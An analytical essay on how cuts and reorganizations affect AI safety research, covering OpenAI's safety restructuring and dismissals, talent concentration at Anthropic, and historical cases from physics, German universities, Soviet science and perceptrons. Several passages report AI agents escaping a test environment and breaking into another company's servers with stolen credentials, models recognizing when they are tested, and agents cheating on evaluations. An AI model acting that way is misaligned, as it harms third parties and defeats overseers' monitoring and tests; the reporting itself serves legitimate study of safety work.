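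Another example is OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, a continued hold on OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, and a new monitoring system. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

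OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This isn't comparable with Superalignment's 20%, which was a share of all the computing power the company had secured. But the monitoring suggests why integration could help. Superalignment had to compete with other teams for computing power, while monitoring gets it automatically because OpenAI now requires monitoring for certain work. The incident may explain the spending better than the new reporting lines do, since a company that has just broken into somebody else's servers has strong reasons to spend more on safety under any structure.

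### The dispute over Preparedness

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, added the denial to an article based on the newspaper's report and acknowledged that it would have been right to ask OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its account.

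Both sides agree on how OpenAI has divided the work, but they differ mainly over whether the people doing it still form a team. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the restructuring as "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

Constantin's objection that no single team now has the whole picture matters because risks can combine. A cybersecurity specialist might tolerate a model's hacking ability as long as the model stays inside its test environment, while a colleague who studies containment might accept a weak barrier as long as the model can't hack. Each could approve the model, assuming the other had dealt with the problem. Several such risks combined in the Hugging Face incident, where the agents got out of their environment and used stolen credentials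 to get information they needed for a task.

OpenAI could answer that Jain oversees all three areas. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of leaders from across the company, the Safety Advisory Group, also recommends safeguards. Senior management can reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. So, at least on paper, some people do see the whole risk. But they have other duties and depend on what the specialists tell them. A dedicated team can run the tests itself and look for combinations that nobody has reported.

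A single safety team is not guaranteed to prevent incidents either. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident before its Preparedness team was reportedly broken up, so having that team did not prevent it. The company later admitted that its monitoring at the time did not cover every training run and every use of a model with tools.

OpenAI's argument is persuasive for building safeguards, because engineers build them better when they work with the people training the model. It is much weaker for deciding whether a model is safe enough to launch. Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety, so Glaese may settle disagreements between the two that an independent head of safety could have taken to the chief executive. OpenAI could get most of the benefits of integration and still keep a small separate group to assess the combined risk.

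The reorganization also coincided with a loss of experienced people. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, the former safety leader Sandhini Agarwal and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left that summer. An unnamed source told Axios (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026) that a wave of leadership departures was a long-overdue clearing out of underperformers, which is the simplest argument for pruning. But that wave included the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, and the source gave no evidence that the safety leaders had done poor work.

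Google is moving staff in roughly the opposite direction. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, it is transferring its 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind, which builds its models, to its global affairs department. Critics fear that the team will lose access and independence and find it harder to detect threats. If Chen is right that safety staff need to be close to the developers, the move is a mistake even if all 90 people keep their jobs. Distance from the developers can make a team more independent, but a department that also handles government relations has its own reasons to avoid bad news.

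### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not say what the violations were.

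The three gave different explanations for their firings. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had objected to her opening an executive's email. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

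Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended themselves in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. They wrote that Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported the accidental click within minutes. Balesni, they wrote, had been seeking an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders. All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press, and argued that the leak had damaged their own work.

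In their letter, Korbak and colleagues concede some of the events, including the opened email and the sharing of edited material, so much of the dispute is about what the rules allowed. They say OpenAI was still writing its policies during an investigation without precedent, and that they followed the norms of the time. OpenAI says the policies were clear. The company has a legitimate need to protect secrets, especially security details about a model that may be exceptionally good at hacking, and it may have evidence that it can't publish. The three researchers have an interest in defending their reputations. Outsiders can't tell which account is right.

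Neither account suggests that Korbak's or Balesni's research was weak. Korbak had been investigating why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, one of OpenAI's most urgent problems. Korbak can continue at another employer, but without Astra's training data or the colleagues who built the model. Balesni's negotiations depended on trust between particular people at rival companies, and a successor might need months to rebuild it.

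The larger effect may be on the people who stayed. Korbak and colleagues warned that others would become afraid to raise concerns or to work closely with outside experts, and they asked OpenAI to publish clear rules for such work. If staff become more cautious, less knowledge will pass between companies and outside groups, a loss that headcounts don't measure. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, which has not happened so far. In September, OpenAI had promised to give independent evaluators lasting access like an employee's, and in November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and Goodfire among the four groups it would embed.

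### Concentration at Anthropic

Many of the people who left OpenAI went to Anthropic, and some in the field think Anthropic now employs more than half of the field's technical talent, if abler researchers count for more. This is only an impression, since there is no agreed way to weight researchers by ability, and it applies much less to policy, forecasting or public advocacy. People also move to OpenAI from other safety organizations. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni helped found Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception.

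Concentration has advantages for technical research. Some of the most worrying behaviour appears only in the largest models, which outsiders often can't train or inspect. Companies also publish some of their findings late or not at all, so an independent researcher may spend a year discovering something Anthropic's researchers already know. Someone who moves to Anthropic gets better models, more computing power and more expert colleagues, and could plausibly become 50% more productive, the figure used in the formula's example. Displacement is probably modest too, because a fast-growing company creates many new posts.

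But a field with one dominant employer is more exposed to that employer's mistakes. Suppose each research group has a 30% chance of wrongly abandoning a good agenda. If three groups pursue the agenda and decide independently, the chance that all of them abandon it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they merge into one group, the chance is 30%. Real groups read the same papers and copy one another, so the benefit of having three is smaller than this, but not zero. Anthropic's interpretability team moved towards work that would help within 6 to 18 months. This would have affected the field much more if no other groups had continued the older research.

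Outside groups also do work that a company's own staff can't do credibly. OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident because METR was independent. If METR's best people all joined Anthropic, they might produce more research, but they could no longer investigate Anthropic independently, and OpenAI would be unlikely to give a competitor's employees access to its systems. Anthropic's staff may also find it harder to conclude that the company should slow down, since their salaries and often their shares depend on its success.

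Small groups can also notice things first. Balesni studied misalignment at Apollo before moving to OpenAI and, according to the dismissed researchers' letter, was one of the first people to notice that AI models had begun to recognize when they were being tested. The same awareness later helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 pass Anthropic's alignment tests. So problems that outsiders find can become research projects inside the companies.

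Losing a researcher from an outside group does more harm when few such groups remain. A move to Anthropic may have been clearly good for the field in 2021, when the company was new and small. In 2026, the benefits and harms of such a move may be much more evenly balanced if it takes away one of the few people who can check the company's work.

### The money saved on the Super Collider

Money freed by cancelling a project may not go to other work, even when people expect it to. The best-known example in physics is the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the US government began building in Texas. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion, and Congress cancelled it in October 1993 after spending about $2 billion.

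Some of the opposition to the collider came from other physicists, including Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied the properties of solids. He had argued before Congress that smaller fields were at least as fundamental, produced more useful results and needed the money more. Some scientists hoped that cancelling the collider would leave more money for other fields, though not all critics expected a direct transfer.

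The collider's money mostly didn't go to better work. Congress had set aside $640 million for the collider in the 1994 budget year, and that money was spent on closing it down. Later budgets had no collider money to redistribute. Many members of Congress had voted to cancel the project to reduce the deficit, and limits on total spending meant that physics had to compete for any savings with everything else the government did.

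The way Congress divides its budget made a transfer even harder. The collider's money came from the bill that funds energy and water projects, including dams and harbours. The National Science Foundation funded much of the research that the critics wanted to protect, and its money came from a different bill, which also covered veterans' services and housing. Savings on the collider therefore could not go directly to university laboratories studying solids.

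Two particle physics projects, a new accelerator at Stanford and an upgrade at Fermilab, near Chicago, went ahead, but physicists had planned them before the cancellation. The Department of Energy's particle physics budget barely outpaced inflation for the rest of the decade. In 1997 the United States agreed to contribute $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider. This was a real transfer to similar work, but it came four years after the cancellation and was about a twentieth of what the Texas machine would have cost.

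Federal support for physics research as a whole was lower at the end of the 1990s than in 1993, after inflation. The cancellation did not cause all of this decline, because military research budgets were also shrinking after the Cold War. Other physics might have fared worse if the collider had kept growing. Anderson may have been right that the money could do more good elsewhere, but the physicists who hoped to benefit had no control over where it went.

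When Coefficient Giving turns down an AI safety grant, the money stays with a donor who plans to spend it on the same cause. But if OpenAI closes a safety team, any computing power this frees goes back to a company that also needs it to train and sell its products, and safety researchers have to compete for it again.

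## How fast lost research capacity comes back

There is little evidence on how long it takes to restart a closed research agenda in AI safety, because most of the field's contractions are recent and few people have tried to reverse one. Economists have measured recoveries in other sciences. The most useful cases are those in which scientists lost their jobs, buildings, funding or a leading colleague for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. Otherwise, a slow recovery might only mean that the work was weak to begin with.

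### German universities after 1933

In April 1933, a Nazi law ordered the removal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. More than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their posts. During the Second World War, Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses both events to compare the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings and equipment.

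When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run and stayed lower in the long run. If departments' output followed a bell curve, that drop would move a median department to about the 42nd percentile. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced a department's output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect did not last.

The sizes of the two effects are hard to compare because a tenth of a department's staff may not cost the same to replace as a tenth of its buildings. How long the effects lasted is more informative. A university with money can rebuild a laboratory and order new instruments. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, note that basic equipment is readily available on the market, but specialized apparatus may not be.

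Replacing people was harder, even though universities could advertise the empty posts. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) summarizes Waldinger's related studies, which traced the lasting decline to weaker hires. Losing colleagues did not make the scientists who stayed less productive. Presumably a department that had lost its best people found it hard to attract others as good. An AI safety agenda could also fail to recover if all its posts were filled, but with weaker researchers.

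Ukraine may provide another test. Ganguli and Waldinger found in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists were publishing about 10% fewer papers than before the Russian invasion. The war had damaged buildings or equipment at 22% of the top universities, and about 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. If Ukraine follows the German pattern, the departures will affect research for longer than the damage to buildings and equipment, unless those scientists return.

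### What the émigrés did for American chemistry

Research capacity that a department loses can move to another country. Of the 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts. Moser and colleagues traced 26 of them to professional work in the United States, 26 to Britain and about 30 to other countries. So roughly nine in ten of the 93 continued to work, a higher share than the 80% in the formula's example.

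Moser and colleagues measured the effect on American invention by comparing 60 classes of technology in which the émigrés held patents with 106 classes in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by US inventors rose 31% more in the émigrés' classes. The émigrés might have joined fields that were about to grow anyway, so the researchers made a second estimate based on the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and found a rise of 71%.

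Moser and colleagues think the second figure is higher because émigrés tended to end up in less promising fields. Some employers would not hire Jews. The chemical company DuPont turned away Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. The estimated effect is noticeably smaller after accounting for trends that began before the émigrés arrived, so its exact size is uncertain.

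The growth came from inventors new to these fields. American inventors already working in them did not become more productive, but the émigrés attracted others, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Twenty-six émigrés could have a large effect because they drew in and taught many more people.

But this took years. The émigrés' own patent applications increased around 1937, and their co-inventors became especially active after 1940. War, visa rules and antisemitism all slowed the process, but some of the delay was probably the time it takes to pass on expertise.

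Arrivals can also crowd out people who are already there. Moser and colleagues cite a study by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, which found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians in the same specialties moved to the United States, possibly because journal space and other resources were limited. This is the displacement problem described earlier, and a field with a growing budget, like AI safety in 2026, should suffer less from it.

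### Gaps in funding

A much smaller shock can also drive scientists away. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied delays in NIH grants. The researchers linked universities' payment records to tax and earnings data to track everyone in a laboratory, including students and technicians.

Tham and colleagues studied laboratories that relied on a single R01, the NIH's standard research project grant. When funding lapsed for more than 30 days, the chance that a member of the laboratory was later not working in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies an increase from about 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of these additional people appear to have left the country permanently. Trainees were affected most. Tham and colleagues found no such effect in laboratories with several R01 grants, which could presumably pay people from another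 grant while they waited.

The NIH caused far larger interruptions in 2025. It terminated 2,291 grants and withdrew $2.45 billion from them, according to Oliveira et al. (2026) in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*. It froze another 1,534 grants partway through, according to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts*.

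The NIH's total spending soon recovered, or never fell. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reported government figures showing that the agency gave out more in the year to September 2025 than in the year before, and that by July 2026 it was again ahead of the previous year's pace. But Grant Witness, a group that tracks the cuts, estimated that university researchers were still short by more than $500 million because of disrupted NIH grants. Higher total spending does not help a laboratory that has lost its grant, or bring back a technician who has taken another job.

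A court ordered the NIH to restore some of the grants. Rebecca Fielding-Miller led a survey of 941 researchers with terminated grants, and she and her co-authors warned that even a temporary stop can undo years of building trust with study participants. CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* also quotes Fielding-Miller's concern that science may lose the trainees in these laboratories and all their future work. The survey did not measure these later losses, but Tham and colleagues' results make them plausible.

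A cut can also leave many researchers with too little money to run a laboratory. *The Potential for an Innovation Winter* (Brown, 2026) models the 40% cut to university research that the Trump administration proposed and Congress rejected. Brown treats a professor with less than $100,000 a year for research as largely inactive. At 26 of 146 engineering schools, more than half of the professors were already below that level. In the model, an equal cut for every school raises the number of such schools to 69, or to 36 under a different assumption about how professors lose grants. These estimates are rough because Brown assumes that grants at every school follow the same pattern as at Boston University.

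### Emergency grants for Soviet scientists

If gaps are so damaging, a little money at the right time might prevent much of the loss. The best evidence comes from the collapse of the Soviet Union, when public funding for science nearly disappeared. By 1993, Russia had lost about a third of its researchers in universities and industrial laboratories.

That year a foundation set up by the financier George Soros offered scientists across the former Soviet Union $500 each, roughly a year's salary. Applicants needed three publications in approved journals since 1988, a low income and a plan to spend most of the year on research. Nobody reviewed their proposals, and the money arrived four months after the announcement. Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, reports that over 28,000 scientists received grants, which at $500 each comes to about $14 million.

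The strict publication rule allowed a fair comparison between scientists who barely qualified and those who narrowly missed. Near the cutoff, the grant more than doubled scientists' publications and made them more likely to stay in science, and the effects were long-lasting. In an earlier version of the paper, Ganguli (2011) found that the effect on staying in science was strongest in the poorer regions outside Moscow. In Moscow, where moving abroad was easier, the grant reduced emigration.

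These results apply to scientists with about three recent publications and may not hold for the most productive ones. They also depend on how desperate the situation was. Studies of grants in rich countries usually find small effects, partly because rejected applicants can often find money elsewhere.

### When a leading scientist dies

The strongest evidence for the pruning side comes from studies of the deaths of eminent scientists, though it also gives reason for caution. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) found that when leading life scientists died while still active, their collaborators' output fell. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) then examined the effect on the subject as a whole.

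"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examined 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61. It identified the small subfields around each scientist's recent papers, based on the papers' content rather than on collaborations or citations, and compared them with similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived.

After a death, former collaborators published less in the subfield, while other scientists published more. In an earlier version of the paper, the increase among non-collaborators averaged 8.6%. Their articles drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Most of the new authors came from other fields, although Azoulay and colleagues had expected rivals within the subfield to take over.

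Both findings can be true because they concern different people. A star's collaborators lose a source of ideas, contacts and half-finished projects, while outsiders may find the subject more inviting without its most famous figure. Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the stars, not because the stars controlled grants or journals.

The fall in collaborators' output supports the view that contractions destroy capacity, since it suggests that a good team produces more than its members would separately. The arrival of outsiders supports the view that contractions can be healthy, because a successful leader can keep a field on one approach for too long, and the people best placed to find another may not have joined the field yet.

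But a death is a poor model of a funding cut, because the NIH does not reduce its budget when an eminent biologist dies. The money that would have gone to that person can go to somebody else. The scientists in the study had received an average of $16.6 million each from the NIH over their careers. A funder who closes an agenda to save money removes both the leader and the grants that newcomers would need. The deaths are more like a funder replacing an agenda's leaders while continuing to pay for research on the same problem.

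Outsiders also entered less often when the star's former collaborators could limit access to funding or journals, or when the subfield was close-knit. Both obstacles could be serious in AI safety, where a few donors provide most of the philanthropic money and many researchers know one another.

### What carries over to a young field

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, or to projects as large as those in particle physics. In AI safety, agent foundations is close to pure mathematics, while studying the largest models requires the resources of a big company. Interpretability is somewhere in between, and many machine learning researchers could move into it. Newcomers might therefore revive an interpretability agenda fairly quickly, but it might be years before someone with the right background takes up an agent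 foundations agenda.

Germany's lasting loss of people is probably the most relevant finding for AI safety. The field needs little specialized equipment, and a team with money can rent computing power, so people are usually the hardest part to replace. Access to unreleased models is an exception.

AI safety should recover more easily than a German department in one respect, because people can restart a research agenda anywhere, while the department had to rebuild in one place. A researcher who moves from London to San Francisco is not lost to the field. But chemistry was a mature science with textbooks, journals and thousands of trained people in other countries, and an AI safety agenda pursued by five people may have none of these.

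The main difference is that American chemistry had decades to benefit from the émigrés, while many people in AI safety think the important decisions will come within a few years. If moving took two years instead of half a year in the formula's example, the closure would leave the field 19 units worse off instead of 1. Most safety researchers change jobs much faster than refugees could in the 1930s, but a long interruption can still make an otherwise sensible closure harmful.

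Short gaps are easier to prevent. A small nonprofit that depends on one donor is in much the same position as a laboratory with a single R01 grant, and it could lose staff while waiting for a decision even if the funding is eventually approved. AI safety researchers can also earn far more elsewhere, so some may leave sooner than a Russian chemist would have in 1993, and a bridging fund would probably have to pay within weeks. At a salary of $150,000, three months' pay for ten researchers would be $375,000, which is far more per person than Soros paid but small compared with the field's budget.

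Soros's foundation could act quickly because its rule required almost no judgment. A publication rule would work less well in AI safety, where it would exclude many newcomers and people whose employers keep their results private. Donors could instead guarantee a few months' pay to anyone whose funder closes during their grant, and decide later whether to support the work for longer.

### Whether AI makes restarting cheaper

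All of this evidence comes from a time when only people could rebuild a research programme, but AI agents can now do some of the work. The nearest case to AI agents restarting a closed team's agenda involves training a strong model under a weaker supervisor, which OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that worked on the problem by proposing ideas, running experiments and building on the results. Anthropic reported that nine agents scored 0.97 on one set of chat data, where a score of 1 meant doing as well as a model trained on correct answers, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

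The agents revived the agenda by building on earlier work. The original researchers had already defined the problem and a way to score progress, and Jan Leike, who had led Superalignment, co-wrote the study. The agents greatly reduced the resources needed to search for solutions, but that search was only part of the old team's work.

A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattering agreement with users. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results. A method counted only if it left the model's general abilities largely intact.

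Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents overtook the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, compared with 20% for the methods of six human researchers.

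The contest favoured the agents. The people could not test or improve their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each problem and kept the best, so some of their lead was luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. Even so, an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run. Five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus the computing power for training, while eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

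Restarting a closed agenda may not require the original team, at least for problems like the ones tested, because giving the agents a human idea as a starting point did not improve their methods. A written record seemed to matter more. On one problem, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap after a review of earlier research and 20.7% without it. This compares only two runs, but it suggests that a team that publishes its methods makes its agenda easier to reopen. MIRI kept most of its engineering programme private, so agents trying to restart it would have little to read.

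The agents also tended to choose popular methods. On flattery, 98% of their methods belonged to one family, which was already prominent in published research. Without instructions to do otherwise, agents may revive a popular approach and overlook a neglected one, so a funder who wanted them to revive an unusual agenda might have to ask for it explicitly. When Chen and colleagues made the agents propose something more novel, the result was much better on one problem in a broader test of behaviour and worse on another.

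All ten problems were also ones that researchers could already measure. Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then gave it a title that limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. They say the results may not extend to open-ended research, where success is hard to check.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crisp" research tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a future model. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgment is wrong in consistent ways. If people train AI agents by rewarding answers they approve of, the agents will tend to make the mistakes that people fail to notice.

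Scientists normally correct such errors over time. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity persuaded them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers may not have time to correct their errors, because people might discover that a reassuring conclusion was wrong only after releasing a dangerous system.

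Agents may also cheat. In Chen and colleagues' study, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Bowkis and colleagues cite a higher rate for Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Clear tests make cheating easier to catch, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether an agent has correctly reconstructed the reasoning behind a closed theoretical agenda.

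Choosing which agenda to reopen is a fuzzy task, and the TASTE results described earlier give little reason to leave it to current models. Using many agents may not help much, since copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, which makes a dozen of them a weaker check on a conclusion than a dozen people with different training.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* argues, more hopefully, that AI agents could do a huge amount of work testing and improving ways to evaluate research, including how people supervise AI on tasks they find hard to judge. Agents that are good at measurable work might then make more of the remaining work measurable. This is plausible, but people would still have to decide whether the new measurements captured what they cared about, which requires some of the expertise that a contraction can destroy.

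If AI reduced the restart cost in the formula's example from 30 units to 5, the closure would gain 1.5 units instead of losing 1. A funder can reasonably count on some of this saving for an agenda with good benchmarks and a full published record. For agent foundations, it would be safer to assume the restart cost has hardly changed and to keep a few people in the field, even though a funder who wants measurable results may be tempted to cut that field first.

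## Ideas dropped in a contraction that later proved valuable

People who worry about contractions often point to neural networks, which most AI researchers had given up on by about 1970 and which every leading AI system now relies on. The history is more complicated than the usual account, and it gives less support to either side of the argument about contractions. In that account, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT ended work on neural networks with their 1969 book *Perceptrons* and set the field back several decades.

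### What a perceptron could learn

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. His Mark 1 machine had a "retina" of 400 light sensors, 512 association units and 8 output units. Each association unit had fixed connections to at most 40 sensors. All the learning happened in the last layer. Each output unit there added up weighted signals from the association units and fired if the total exceeded a threshold.

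The machine adjusted its weights after each mistake. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of the weights could do the job, this procedure would find one after a finite number of corrections. But for some jobs no such setting exists. The simplest example is "exclusive-or", where a unit should fire if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose it fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, with each x equal to 1 if that input is on and 0 if it is off. The weights then have to meet four requirements:

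- With both inputs off, the unit stays silent, so 0 ≤ θ.
- With only the first input on, it fires, so w₁ > θ.
- With only the second input on, it fires, so w₂ > θ.
- With both inputs on, it stays silent, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third requirements gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth requirement.

Adding one "hidden" unit solves the problem. If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are on and then sends −2 to the output. The total is then 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output stays off. Researchers already knew this in 1961, according to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991). But they had no reliable way to train hidden units, because nobody had a general rule for deciding which weights to change when a network with several layers gave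 a wrong answer.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert studied perceptrons with one trainable layer, in which each association unit takes input from only a small part of the picture. Without some such limit, a single association unit could perform any task by itself, and the theory would be trivial. They defined a perceptron's "order" as the largest number of points that feed into any one association unit, and asked what order various tasks require.

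One task was parity, deciding whether the number of dark points is odd or even. (Exclusive-or is parity for two points.) Minsky and Papert proved that at least one unit has to see the entire retina. Another task was connectedness, deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. For this task, the number of points that some units must look at keeps growing with the size of the picture, and it reaches many hundreds on a 100 × 100 retina.

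Their proof for units that each cover only a small circle is short. It starts with a long figure in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both ends leaves the figure in two pieces again. Let S be the output unit's total for the original figure, minus the threshold. The figure is not connected, so S ≤ 0. No association unit covers both ends, so if changing the left end adds a to the total and changing the right end adds b, changing both adds a + b. To classify the two connected figures correctly, the perceptron must have S + a > 0 and S + b > 0. Adding these gives 2S + a + b > 0, and because S ≤ 0, S + a + b > 0 as well. The perceptron therefore wrongly classifies the last figure as connected, however it is trained. This is the exclusive-or problem again, with the ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

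Minsky and Papert added that ordinary computer programs solve both tasks easily. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people also can't tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. He also said that perceptron researchers had always regarded the one-layer machine as only a first step.

The theorems in *Perceptrons* did not cover networks with several trainable layers. On those, the book offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and described testing this judgement as an important problem. The judgement turned out to be wrong, but by then many readers had taken the theorems as proof that the whole approach was hopeless.

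### How neural networks lost their researchers

Two of the three main American groups had left neural network research before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried repeatedly to train networks with several layers. "I couldn't imagine anything to do it," Widrow told Olazaran, and in about 1965 the group turned to other uses of its learning rule. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), money for neural networks ran out in 1966, and the researchers moved to symbolic AI, in which computers manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. They later built Shakey, a well-known early robot.

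These people did well in their new work. Widrow's rule proved useful in antennas that tune out interference, devices that cancel echoes on long-distance calls, and modems, where it helped telephone lines carry four times as much data. Marcian Hoff, who invented the rule with Widrow, left for Intel and won recognition as the inventor of the microprocessor. A reviewer in 1970 could have called the episode an excellent case of pruning.

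Rosenblatt stayed, and ran short of money. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that his office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never persuaded ARPA to fund him, and Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt's attempts to raise more had failed well before 1969. A colleague at Cornell remembered larger grants, of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and blamed their disappearance on the Mansfield Amendment, a rule in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that limited its research spending to work with direct military relevance. If the colleague was right, the final setback was a funding shock. Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak when he died in a boating accident in 1971.

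The book therefore arrived late in the decline, as what Olazaran calls a "last push". Olazaran (1996), in the later article *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argued that people came to read the proofs as fatal to neural networks because symbolic AI was taking over the field's money and institutions. Minsky gave the book more credit, saying in 1981 that it had stopped papers on perceptrons and was so thorough that it left nothing for beginners to do. By 1988, when neural networks were fashionable again, Papert wrote that AI had "appropriated" the work as a proof that they were universally bad. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many*, also complained that the standard history had given him a part in a fairy tale. Olazaran's account deserves more trust, because both men had an interest in the version they told and Olazaran drew on interviews with people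 from the abandoned projects and their funders.

The book may have done more harm in the years that followed, by giving people a respectable reason not to revisit neural networks. Patrick Winston's leading AI textbook of 1977 never mentioned them, and Elaine Rich's of 1983 dismissed them in two sentences, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. Thousands of people were entering AI while their textbooks told them little or nothing about neural networks. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* reports that membership in the AI special interest group of the main American computing society rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978.

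Olazaran lists about a dozen researchers who carried on, including Geoffrey Hinton and Teuvo Kohonen in Europe, Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan. Much of this work moved closer to brain science and psychology, where networks were judged by what they explained about the brain and weren't expected to compete with symbolic programs. Even the Lighthill Report of 1973, which a British research council had commissioned to justify cutting off a leading AI laboratory, was favourable to computer models of the brain. Neural network research survived partly because a neighbouring field had its own funding and standards.

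### Backpropagation and the wait for hardware

The missing training rule was backpropagation, which works out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error. For one training example, it goes as follows:

1. Each unit applies a smooth function f to its total input a, in place of an all-or-nothing threshold, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output.
2. The network processes the example, and the program measures the error.
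3. For each output unit k, the program calculates δₖ, the rate at which the error would change if the unit's total input changed.
4. For each hidden unit j, it calculates δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) × Σₖ wⱼₖδₖ. A hidden unit gets more of the blame if it has strong connections to units that are themselves to blame.
5. Each weight then changes by −η × δ × s, where δ belongs to the unit that receives the signal, s is the signal that passed along the connection, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

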